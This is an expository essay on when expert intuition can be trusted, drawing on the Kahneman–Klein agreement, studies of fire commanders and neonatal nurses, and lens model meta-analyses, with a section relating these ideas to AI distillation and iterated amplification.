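# When expert intuition can be trusted, and what this implies for distilled AI judgment

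## The two research traditions, their agreement, and the idea of distillation

In the psychology of judgment, an intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning or awareness of what prompted it. A nurse who feels that a patient is about to get worse has an intuition, and so does an investor with a hunch about a share. Some intuitions are remarkably accurate and others are worthless, and the feeling that comes with an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy. Psychologists have therefore looked for other ways to tell when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

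Two research traditions have studied when expert intuition can be trusted. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study experienced people at work and mostly describe what their intuition achieves. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition compare people's judgments with statistical and logical standards and mostly describe the errors they find. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the heuristics-and-biases approach, and Gary Klein, a leading figure in naturalistic decision making, published the article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, in which they agreed on the conditions an intuition must meet to be trusted. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers train fast models to give directly the answers that a slower process would reach.

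### How fire commanders decide

Naturalistic decision making grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly identify the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them at all. In the mid-1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied officers in command at fires, where people can die if a decision is too slow. They first reported their results in 1986, and *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gave the full account.

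They interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience, about 32 incidents. Most of the incidents were fires, and all were chosen because they were challenging or unusual. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through the decision points, which they defined as moments when more than one course of action was open. They had expected the officers to compare only two options because there would be no time for more. Most officers reported comparing no options, and many did not feel that they had made a decision. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers checked that one existed by asking what a foolish novice might have done.

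The officers handled 127 of the 156 decision points by recognizing a familiar type of situation and taking the action that goes with it. At 11 points they had to invent a course of action. They compared options side by side at the remaining points, fewer than 12% of the total. Close to half of those comparisons came from a single oil pumping station fire, which burned for almost a week, was outside the local crews' experience and left time for consultation. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute.

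Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. The commander takes in cues, such as the color of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof, and the pattern matches a prototype, a general type of situation formed in memory from many similar cases. The match brings to mind expectations about what will happen next and the most typical course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place. If the imagined attempt succeeds, the commander gives the order. If it runs into difficulty, the commander modifies the action or, if no modification helps, drops it and considers the next most typical one. The commander evaluates options one at a time, without ever comparing them with each other.

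One rescue shows the whole sequence. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semiconscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and when he imagined the crew moving her into position, he saw that this would endanger her and them. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a new way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. A ladder belt goes on from behind and has one buckle, so he sent for one. All this happened less than a minute after he arrived.

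The belt was made for sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer. A person who takes the first option that survives a mental test can miss a better one that never came to mind. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, had named this way of choosing "satisficing", meaning settling for an option that is good enough. The fireground model adds that satisficing can work so quickly because experience makes a workable option one of the first to come to mind.

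Expectations play a large part in this model. In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house became intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues inferred that the cue was a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which did not fit together as they normally do.

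In these interviews, the officers described their own thinking from memory, sometimes years later, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions alike. But the interviewers probed first for deliberate comparison and turned to other descriptions only when they could not find it. They had also picked difficult incidents, where comparison should have been most common. The finding that commanders rarely compare options is therefore fairly solid. The interviews do not establish whether commanders decide well, because the researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, and they found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. Stuart_Armstrong, reviewing this literature on LessWrong, judged recognition strongest under time pressure and with plenty of experience to draw on, and weaker where someone must justify a choice or work through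 a large number of combinations.

### What the neonatal nurses saw

If a model starts from cues, it matters whether anyone can identify them. The best-known attempt to do so involved nurses caring for premature and sick newborns in intensive care. One of the main dangers there is sepsis, an infection that spreads through the bloodstream. A blood culture can confirm it but takes 24 hours, by which time the infant may be beyond help. Experienced nurses often suspected sepsis before the blood test showed it, but at first they could not explain how.

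*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes interviews with 19 of these nurses. The interviewers asked about particular infants and went through each case in detail, because people tend to give unreliable answers when asked for their reasons in general. *The Power of Intuition* (Klein, 2004) retells one case under invented names. Linda, a trainee in the unit, was looking after a baby who seemed to be doing well. Darlene, who had six years in neonatal intensive care, walked past near the end of the shift and thought the baby "just looked funny". She looked more closely, checked the chart, asked Linda one question and called the doctor, who started antibiotics at once. The blood culture came back positive a day later. Linda had noticed nearly all the same signs but had an innocent explanation for each.

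| Sign | How the trainee took it | How the experienced nurse took it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature falling over four readings, still in the normal range | The baby was cold, so she turned up the heat each time | A possible first sign of infection |
| A heel prick for a blood sample still bleeding | Perhaps a clumsy prick; she did not know how soon bleeding should stop | A danger sign |
| Sleepiness | Babies sleep a lot | Lethargy |
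| Mottled skin with a slight olive tinge | Newborns change color for no clear reason | Possible infection |
| Rounded belly | Normal bloating as digestion matures | Food staying in the stomach, part of the same pattern |

According to Klein and colleagues, the baby's color alarmed Darlene at first glance, and the other signs then fitted a pattern she already knew. She did not reach her judgment by adding up symptoms until they passed some threshold. The interviews as a whole revealed a range of such cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues in a follow-up study with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training program for new staff.

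Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method to study a different disease, a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who get it. Nursing textbooks listed its signs without separating early from late ones, but the nurses did separate them. One or two early digestive signs, such as increasing abdominal girth, made them watch the infant more closely. Two or more of these, combined with signs of infection, generally led them to alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, called for immediate action. Militello also compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five who had one to three years in the unit, and was surprised to find few differences in how they assessed the risk. Two years of practice may be enough for this task, though the evidence comes from only five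 less experienced nurses.

These studies show that an intuition that seems mysterious can rest on observable signs, but they do not measure how often such intuitions are right. The nurse's story describes a success, and an interview study does not count the infants who looked funny to someone but were well. Militello asked about mistaken hunches and missed cases but reported no error rate. Klein, Pliske and their co-authors treat such interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records of what happened.

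### A harder standard

The heuristics-and-biases tradition began with a study of experts' statistical intuitions. In 1969, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various realistic research situations. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, breaking rules they knew well. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of guessing. Their skepticism built on the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had found in 1954 that simple statistical formulas predicted people's behavior better than clinicians did in almost every comparison.

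This tradition attributes intuitions that don't come from skill to heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered a question about her reading and converted the answer into a grade. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average student's grades. Such shortcuts often work well enough, but the intuitions they produce are less trustworthy than those that come from experience with the task itself, and both kinds come to mind in the same way.

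The two traditions also measure experts against different standards. The studies that Meehl reviewed compared professionals with the best available model. If a formula that combines a few variables predicts new cases better than a professional who has the same information, the professional's performance is suboptimal. Naturalistic researchers seldom have a formula or even a score, so they use the best practitioners as the standard. They usually identify these practitioners by their colleagues' opinion, provided there is a consensus and some evidence that it reflects real success. A fire captain counts as an expert if others say that a fire would have spread less had that captain been there.

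Both standards can be applied to one person with opposite results. Suppose that the average member of some profession judges 60 cases in 100 correctly, its most admired practitioner 70, and a simple formula 75. Compared with colleagues, the practitioner is an expert from whom beginners should learn. But the practitioner still makes mistakes that the formula would avoid, so an employer might do better with the formula. These two comparisons are compatible, and much of the quarrel between the traditions came from treating one as if it were the other. The peer standard carries a particular risk, since a profession can rank its members confidently while all of them share the same error. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and see a danger in using a way of reasoning as the standard.

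### The 2009 agreement

Kahneman and Klein agreed on a definition of intuition that Simon had given in 1992. A cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, a nurse who sees that an infant is ill does the same kind of thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither needs to be able to name the cues.

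Two conditions follow from the definition. For recognition to work, the environment must offer cues that actually go with the situation being judged, because otherwise memory can store only coincidences. The person must also have had the opportunity to learn which cues go with which situations. An intuition that meets only one of these conditions may still be right, but Kahneman and Klein attribute its success to luck.

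The article concludes that skilled intuition requires a high-validity environment and adequate opportunity to learn. An environment has high validity if there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. Adequate opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. If an environment provides valid cues and good feedback, skill will eventually develop "in individuals of sufficient talent".

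Without that last proviso, anyone who had spent long enough in a regular environment with good feedback would count as a trustworthy judge. Kahneman and Klein do not accept this, because although every normal child learns to tell cats from dogs, not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. If either condition is missing, there is good reason to distrust the judge, but meeting both shows only that the judge has had the chance to become skilled.

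The agreement is useful because an outsider can apply it without asking how sure the expert feels. Kahneman and Klein place medicine and firefighting in environments of fairly high validity. They put validity close to zero for predicting the prices of individual shares and for long-term political forecasts, relying for the latter on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. They do not say how much validity or practice is enough, so the agreement is more useful for ranking cases than for setting a cutoff.

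Some differences between Kahneman and Klein remained, and by their own account the sharpest were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts exposed, and Klein still recoiled from the word "bias". They also had different hunches about how often professional intuition fails. Their practical disagreements came out in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Klein thought executives should listen to their intuitions about major strategic decisions, where validity is moderate, though he also said that nobody should ever act on a gut feeling without deliberately evaluating it first. Kahneman distrusted intuition about any problem that is unique or nearly so. He wanted checklists above all where validity is low, to curb overconfidence. Klein wanted them for repetitive work in regular settings, arguing that in an unclear situation it takes expertise to tell whether an item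 on the list applies. Kahneman advised postponing intuition until the information is in, while Klein worried that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

### Which professions do well

An earlier review, *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), had reached a similar conclusion. It argued that the two literatures disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists.

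Kahneman and Klein reproduce two lists of professions that Shanteau drew up from the evidence. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they showed expertise in some of their activities but not in others.

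Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good list from the bad. They included predictable outcomes, ample experience and good feedback, which are close to the 2009 conditions. They also included stimuli that do not change while the expert is judging them, repetitive tasks, and problems that can be broken into parts. This offers only limited support, because Shanteau found the features by examining the same professions they are supposed to explain, so they were bound to fit to some extent. Several of the features also tend to occur together, and the lists alone cannot show which matters most. The three professions on both lists are perhaps the most instructive, since they suggest judging expertise by task rather than by job title.

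### From slow answers to fast ones

AI developers can deliberately produce something like intuition by combining amplification and distillation. Amplification means getting better answers from a model or a person by adding time, helpers or search, or by splitting the question into subquestions. Distillation means training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process, the teacher. These outputs are called the distillation target.

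Suppose a person has to work out whether a long lease makes the tenant pay for a new roof, using a model that is reliable only on short questions. The person asks one copy of the model to find every clause about repairs, another to look up how the lease defines the structure of the building, and a third to search for later amendments. The person then combines the replies into an answer that the model could not have given by itself. This process is called amplification, and it is slow. If the person repeats it for thousands of leases, the questions and final answers can be used to train a new model to go straight from the lease to the answer, which is called distillation. With copies of the new model, the person can take on harder questions, perhaps about a whole portfolio of leases, and use those answers to train the next model.

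Repeating this cycle is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to train models for tasks too difficult for an unaided person to perform or check. The hope is that each round starts from a process that people direct and can follow, so that they can still understand and control the models as the models become more capable.

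The distilled model's answer is much like the nurse's first glance. It comes quickly, without the steps that would justify it, and Simon's account of recognition applies fairly well: features of the question act as cues, and training has stored what goes with them. So one can ask whether those features predict the right answer, and whether training gave the model enough chance to learn the connection. The large difference is that the student model learns from its teacher's answers, while the fire commander learns from fires, where a collapsing floor corrects a mistaken belief about where the fire is. If the teacher is regularly wrong about some kind of lease, a student that copies it perfectly will be wrong in the same way, and nothing in the training will correct it. In the next round, that student helps produce the teacher's answers, so its error can pass to the next model.

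## Valid cues and the predictability of the environment

The first condition in the 2009 agreement is a valid environment, whose cues have stable relationships with later events or with the results of actions. Validity here describes the environment's causal and statistical structure, not the judge's skill. Kahneman and Klein add that it must be possible in principle to specify the cues, as interviewers did for the neonatal nurses.

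### Uncertain but valid environments

Outcomes in a valid environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success even though they often fail. Suppose a poker player must pay $20 to stay in a hand, with one chance in four of winning the $100 already on the table. Staying in will usually fail, but over four such hands the player can expect to gain $100 once and lose $20 three times, for a profit of $40. The relation between the cards and the odds never changes, so a player can learn it, although any single result is a poor guide to whether the decision was good.

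Larrick and Feiler point out that a fair coin, by contrast, offers nothing to learn, so someone may call several tosses correctly but nobody can keep it up. Kahneman and Klein place forecasts of individual share prices close to this extreme, even though companies publish a great deal of information and analysts study it for a living.

The reason is that other investors act on the same information. Suppose a share trades at $100 and newly published sales figures imply that it is worth $110. Investors who notice will buy, pushing the price close to $110. The sales figures are still a good cue to the company's value, but they no longer help predict whether the price will rise or fall from there. Kahneman and Klein think public information is unlikely to predict how well a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect it. The argument does not cover private information, and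 it assumes that enough well-informed people are trading.

Larrick and Feiler conclude that financial analysts can be experts at valuing a company, but that it is extremely difficult to be an expert at predicting changes in its share price. They find the same split in American football. Experts estimate winning margins well over a large sample, but they cannot accurately predict which teams will do better than those estimates. Professional teams' scouts judge college players better than novices would, and the players they rate more highly tend to have better careers. Yet no team reliably chooses better than its rivals, because all of them have invested heavily in the same skill. The validity of cues therefore depends on what is being predicted. Scouts have good cues to how talented a player is, but almost none to which talented players every other team has underrated. Poker escapes this problem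 in part because players hide their cards, so the betting cannot fully reflect what each of them knows.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists often measure validity with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the mid-twentieth century. It treats the outcome and the judgment as two separate functions of the same cues. In one such study, 20 teachers predicted the end-of-year reading scores of 118 kindergarten children from five cues about each child. A researcher can fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the five cues, with one predicting the children's actual scores and the other predicting a teacher's judgments. Comparing the two formulas shows where the teacher's accuracy comes from.

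The lens model equation, from 1964, expresses the comparison in correlations. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

| Term | Name | Meaning for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| r | Accuracy | Correlation between the teacher's predictions and the children's actual scores |
| Re | Predictability | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the actual scores |
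| Rs | Consistency | How closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the teacher's predictions |
| G | Matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums; it is 1 if the teacher weights the cues in the same proportions as the scores require |
| C | Unmodeled knowledge | Correlation between the parts of the scores and of the predictions that the two sums fail to capture |

The equation follows from splitting both the scores and the predictions into a part that the cues explain and a remainder. In a standard regression, the remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the teacher can be accurate in only two ways. The explained parts can agree, which gives the first term, or the remainders can agree, which gives the second. The square roots are the sizes of the remainders, which shrink as the formulas fit better.

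A judge who weights the cues well and applies the weights consistently might have G and Rs both at 0.9. If the judge knows nothing beyond the listed cues, C is 0. When Re is 0.9, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. When Re is 0.3, it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.24. The judge is equally skilled in both environments but three times as accurate in the first. Since neither G nor Rs can exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed Re when C is 0. In the second environment, even a judge who used the cues perfectly would reach only 0.3, explaining 9% of the variation in outcomes.

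Re measures how strongly the cues predict single outcomes but not whether that relationship will last, so it captures only part of what Kahneman and Klein mean by validity. Suppose half the hands in a card game have a 60% chance of winning and the other half a 40% chance. Even a player who knew the exact odds of every hand would achieve a correlation of only 0.2 with wins and losses, because luck settles most individual hands. Re is therefore low, but the odds are stable, so a player can learn them and gain a small advantage that adds up over thousands of hands.

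### Five decades of lens model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), pooled the lens model studies published between 1954 and 2006. It drew on 78 papers that reported the necessary statistics. These covered 259 environments, each consisting of one task under one set of conditions. The studies collected almost 320,000 judgments, with an average of 19 people per environment and 88 judgments per person. Of the environments, 208 came from laboratory experiments and 48 from field studies.

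Average accuracy was 0.55. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79, while C averaged only 0.05. People therefore fell well short of the accuracy the cues allowed, and they lost about as much accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently as by choosing the wrong weights. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and also reports fairly high average accuracy.

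These averages somewhat overstate how accurate everyday judgment is, because most of the environments let people learn the task during the experiment. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out every study with feedback or learning trials, arguing that managers and physicians often get little feedback on their judgments. That left 31 studies with 49 tasks and 1,055 participants. They also corrected the figures for flaws in measurement. For instance, if a reading test is unreliable, even an excellent teacher's predictions will correlate imperfectly with its scores. The correction estimates what the correlation would be if the test were perfectly reliable.

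| Analysis | Tasks | Accuracy | G | Rs | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, environments without learning trials | 67 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected only for sample size | 49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, fully corrected | 49 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

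The two analyses agree fairly well on similar tasks. The corrections raise every component, but they rest partly on assumed values because many studies did not report how reliable their measurements were. The corrected accuracy of 0.45 is an estimate of what judges would score under ideal measurement, and someone deciding whether to rely on a judge usually cares more about the uncorrected figure.

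### Does skill rise with predictability?

Karelaia and Hogarth concluded that people can use cues about equally well in noisy and in predictable environments. Across the environments they studied, predictability had a correlation of about zero with matching, or how well people weight cues (−0.01 in their text and 0.02 in their table), and of 0.08 with consistency, or how steadily people apply those weights. The published version repeats the finding. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition develops only where the environment is regular enough, so one might have expected both matching and consistency to increase with predictability.

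This finding contradicts the idea that noise by itself prevents people from learning how cues relate to outcomes. As the card game shows, a relationship can be weak and still be stable enough to learn. The finding is consistent with the advice to distrust intuition where validity is low, since accuracy rose with predictability (a correlation of 0.40), as expected from the equation. A judge with G and Rs at 0.9 and Re at 0.3 has learned the task very well but still deserves little trust on any single case.

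The studies also provide little evidence about the environments that worried Kahneman and Klein most. Average predictability was high, so few of the environments resembled the stock market, and when Re is close to zero, a judge has hardly any relationship to match. In most of the experiments, the researchers also chose a handful of cues and gave them to the participants. Outside the laboratory, people often have to discover which features matter, and weak cues may be much harder to discover than to weigh.

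The results from field studies are closer to what the agreement suggests. Across 45 field environments, people were more consistent where outcomes were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation between predictability and matching was 0.22, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Perhaps people settle into a steady rule when one works and keep changing their approach when none does. Part of the 0.52 correlation could also come from the method. Researchers calculate predictability (Re) and consistency (Rs) from the same cues and cases, and adding cues to a formula improves its apparent fit even if they are useless. A field study with many cues and few cases would therefore tend to overstate both.

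Matching depended much more on how the cues were arranged. It averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. People were most accurate, at 0.66, where all cues should be weighted equally, and least accurate, at 0.51, where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Predictability was nearly the same in these two groups, 0.82 and 0.84. So two environments can be equally predictable and still differ in how easily people learn to use their cues. People learned best when they were told how the cues relate to the outcome.

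### Experts and novices

Karelaia and Hogarth did not find that experts judged more accurately than novices. Average accuracy was 0.49 in the 27 environments with expert judges and 0.56 in the 200 with novices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts had lower matching scores (0.68 against 0.83), but their tasks were also less predictable. After adjusting for predictability and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the experts matched the environment as well as the novices did and were more consistent. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, expertise was associated with lower accuracy in the published version of the study.

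The experts and the novices were mostly doing different tasks, so neither result shows that experience is useless or harmful. A student learning to combine two artificial cues in a laboratory has an easier task than a psychologist predicting which patients will become violent. Kaufmann and colleagues also found slightly higher accuracy among students than among experts, but only one of their 31 studies, on weather forecasting, had compared the two groups on the same tasks.

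The experts' average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the novices. This suggests that experts often used valid information that the researchers had left out of their formulas, or combined the listed cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. In the lens model, a judge who follows a complicated rule perfectly counts as inconsistent, so the model can understate the kind of skill that experience may bring.

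### The charge of circularity

Low validity can explain why some experts fail only if there is a way to recognize it other than by seeing experts fail. Kahneman and Klein do not always provide one. They argue that experts making long-term political forecasts failed so consistently to do better than newspaper readers that the problem must be in the environment. Someone who reasoned this way every time could never be wrong, because they would attribute every expert failure to low validity.

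In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, three pathologists judged the severity of the disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgments and how long the patients lived was close to zero. The slides may have contained no information about survival, which would mean that Re is low, or the pathologists may have given weight to the wrong features, which would mean that G is low. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

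Kahneman and Klein argue that people are normally good at finding simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. They also report that the many comparisons between clinicians and formulas have found no case in which a formula used a highly valid cue that the clinicians had missed. If they are right, persistent failure is evidence of low validity, but only where feedback was good. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasters get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback, so the forecasters' failure could come from the environment, from the lack of any chance to learn, or from both.

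Baseball shows that experts can overlook valid cues. Kahneman and Klein mention that scouts and managers, despite ample opportunity to learn, often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler add that professional teams overvalued speed compared with power and patience at bat until statistical analysis changed how they assessed players. Someone who judged the validity of the environment by the scouts' performance would have underestimated it.

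### Independent evidence of validity

We can sometimes tell whether an environment has valid cues from how its outcomes arise, without testing anyone's predictions. A fair coin offers no cues to how it will land, and in many laboratory tasks the experimenter decides how strongly the cues predict the outcome. The argument about share prices also needs no tests of analysts, since it starts from how investors behave. It is less certain than the argument about coins because it depends on how quickly and completely prices absorb information.

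More often, researchers have to look for a formula that predicts the outcome from the available cues. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) did this for weather forecasts in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*. Accuracy depended much more on the task, such as forecasting temperature or precipitation, than on the forecaster, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy. The forecasters' accuracy reached 0.96 for temperature and 0.71 to 0.74 for precipitation, about the same as a linear formula's. Only four people took part, two of them students. Still, the study measured predictability from weather records, not from the forecasters' successes, so its explanation of their accuracy is not circular.

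The same method can also show when poor accuracy comes from the judges rather than the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues examined four tasks in which psychologists and other professionals tried to detect lies from polygraph records or to predict violence by prisoners and psychiatric patients. Before correction for measurement flaws, average accuracy was 0.10. Predictability was 0.80 and consistency 0.85, but matching was only 0.17. If these figures are taken at face value, the cues predicted the outcomes well, but the professionals used the wrong ones or weighted them badly.

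The 0.80 may be too high, however, because two of the four tasks involved only 40 patients and 19 cues. A formula with 19 weights can fit 40 cases quite well by chance. Even if all the cues were random numbers, Re would average about 0.7. Unless the researchers used fewer cues or corrected for this effect, the 0.80 may mostly reflect chance. Testing the formula on cases that weren't used to fit it guards against this. If the formula predicts those cases, valid cues exist, regardless of how accurate the experts were.

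Failure to find such a formula is weaker evidence, because the researcher may have recorded the wrong cues or combined them in the wrong way. Expert performance has the same asymmetry. If one forecaster beats the others year after year by more than luck would allow, there must be valid cues to learn, but if all of them fail, it could mean either that no such cues exist or that everyone missed them.

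### Validity depends on the cues a judge can see

Any value of Re is specific to a particular list of cues, and it limits accuracy only for judges who know nothing beyond that list. Suppose a researcher studies the neonatal nurses using only the infants' charts. The formula for predicting infection would leave out skin color, and Re might be low. A nurse who looks at the infant could still be quite accurate, and that accuracy would appear in the equation as part of C. For example, with Re at 0.3, G at 0.9, Rs at 0.6 and C at 0.5, the nurse's accuracy would be 0.54, well above Re.

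Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of this in their data. C averaged 0.03 in studies where researchers gave people the value of each cue, and 0.13 in studies where people had to work out the values or even identify the cues themselves. Among tasks with more than three cues, accuracy was 0.46 when people received the values and 0.62 when they had to find them. This suggests that a prepared list often omits something useful, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that looking for oneself improves judgment.

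The opposite mistake is to credit a judge with cues that only a formula can use. A formula might predict infection from tiny changes in heart rate that no one at the bedside can perceive. That would show that infection is predictable but would give no reason to trust a nurse's intuition. The formula's success supports the nurse's intuition only if the formula uses information the nurse has when making the judgment.

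New instruments can therefore raise the validity of an environment without changing the events being predicted. Stewart and colleagues attributed the success of temperature and precipitation forecasts partly to high-quality information and to guidance from a computer model, which forecasters could consult before making their predictions. A forecaster who could only look at the sky would have far fewer valid cues about the same weather.

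## Practice and feedback as the route from cues to skill

A valid cue helps only someone who has learned what it predicts. Kahneman and Klein expect people to learn this through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Yet in laboratory experiments, people who saw the right answer immediately after each prediction often learned less than those who received an explanation of how the task worked.

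### How feedback teaches, and how it fails

When the fire officer's hose had less effect than it should have, he learned within moments that he had misjudged something about the fire. The feedback was unmistakable, and it bore on one specific belief, about where the fire was.

A teacher who predicts in September how well each child will read in June has a harder time learning from the results. By June the teacher may no longer remember what prompted each prediction. Other things, including the teacher's own lessons, have also affected the child since then, so a wrong prediction may not mean that the teacher misread the cues. Other judges never get a clear result. An analyst who forecasts rising tension between two countries may be unable to say a year later whether the forecast came true. When five interviewers choose an employee together, none of them can tell from the employee's later success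 whether their own impression was sound.

People can learn very little from a single result, even a quick and clear one, when luck plays a large part in it. Luck settles so many poker hands that a player has to learn from the average of many hands. As a rough rule, it takes about 4/r² cases to distinguish a correlation of size r from chance, which is 16 cases for a correlation of 0.5, 44 for 0.3 and 400 for 0.1. Someone who sees ten outcomes a year would need 40 years to notice a cue with a correlation of 0.1, even with a perfect memory.

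### Experiments with several uncertain cues

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on it. In a typical experiment, a person sees the values of a few cues, predicts a number, sees the correct number and moves on to the next case. The experimenter usually adds chance variation, so nobody can be right every time.

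People can learn simple tasks of this kind from outcomes alone. In an experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965), 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues. The correct weights were at first two-thirds, one-third and zero, and the nurses weighted the cues in the right order within 20 trials. After 100 trials the experimenters reversed the weights, and the nurses did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials. In another experiment by the same researchers, 57 people reached an accuracy of about 0.73, where the best possible was 0.83.

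Learners can receive other kinds of information besides outcome feedback. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed these in 1989 and separated three kinds that earlier researchers had grouped as "cognitive feedback", as Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) explain in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of feedback | What it describes | What the teacher might hear |
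|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | What happened after a judgment | This child scored 62 |
| Task information | How the cues relate to the outcome | Knowing letters matters twice as much as age |
| Cognitive information | How the judge has been using the cues | You have been giving letters and age equal weight |
| Functional validity information | How the judge's predictions relate to the task | Your predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the scores |

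Todd and Hammond (1965) showed 72 students cards with a circle, a line across it and a pointer on its edge, and asked them to estimate a number printed on the back. Students who could compare how they used the cues with how well the cues actually predicted the number did better than students who saw only the number. Also showing the number brought no further gain. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, 1994) reports that a 1992 experiment had identified task information as the necessary component of cognitive feedback.

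The results are mixed. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) gave 160 students a task with highly intercorrelated cues. Students who received no information about the task matched the correct weights better than those who received it. Outcome feedback made the students less consistent but slightly improved their match to the correct weights.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who ran many of these experiments, gave his explanation in a 1980 article, *In one word: Not from experience*. He argued that people look for evidence that confirms their ideas, disregard negative information and make assumptions about causes that the data do not support. His experiments suggested that people bring possible rules from memory and use the data only to test them. In one experiment, 32 students learned curved relationships between a single cue and a number. They learned better when the cue was more valid,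 but they also learned rising curves better than falling ones. If the data alone had suggested the rule, the curve's direction should not have mattered.

This account also explains why noise hinders learning. In a noisy task even the correct rule produces errors, so an error gives the learner no clear reason to drop one rule and keep another. Alm and Brehmer (1980) gave students a task with random outcomes, and many never discovered that there was no rule to learn.

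### What practice added across the experiments

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in the learning experiments they had collected. Over an average of 103 trials, accuracy rose by 0.18 from 0.41. The product of matching and consistency, which measures skill separately from how predictable the task is, rose by 0.20 from 0.51.

| Feedback | Environments | Accuracy at the start | Gain in accuracy |
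|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive information | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

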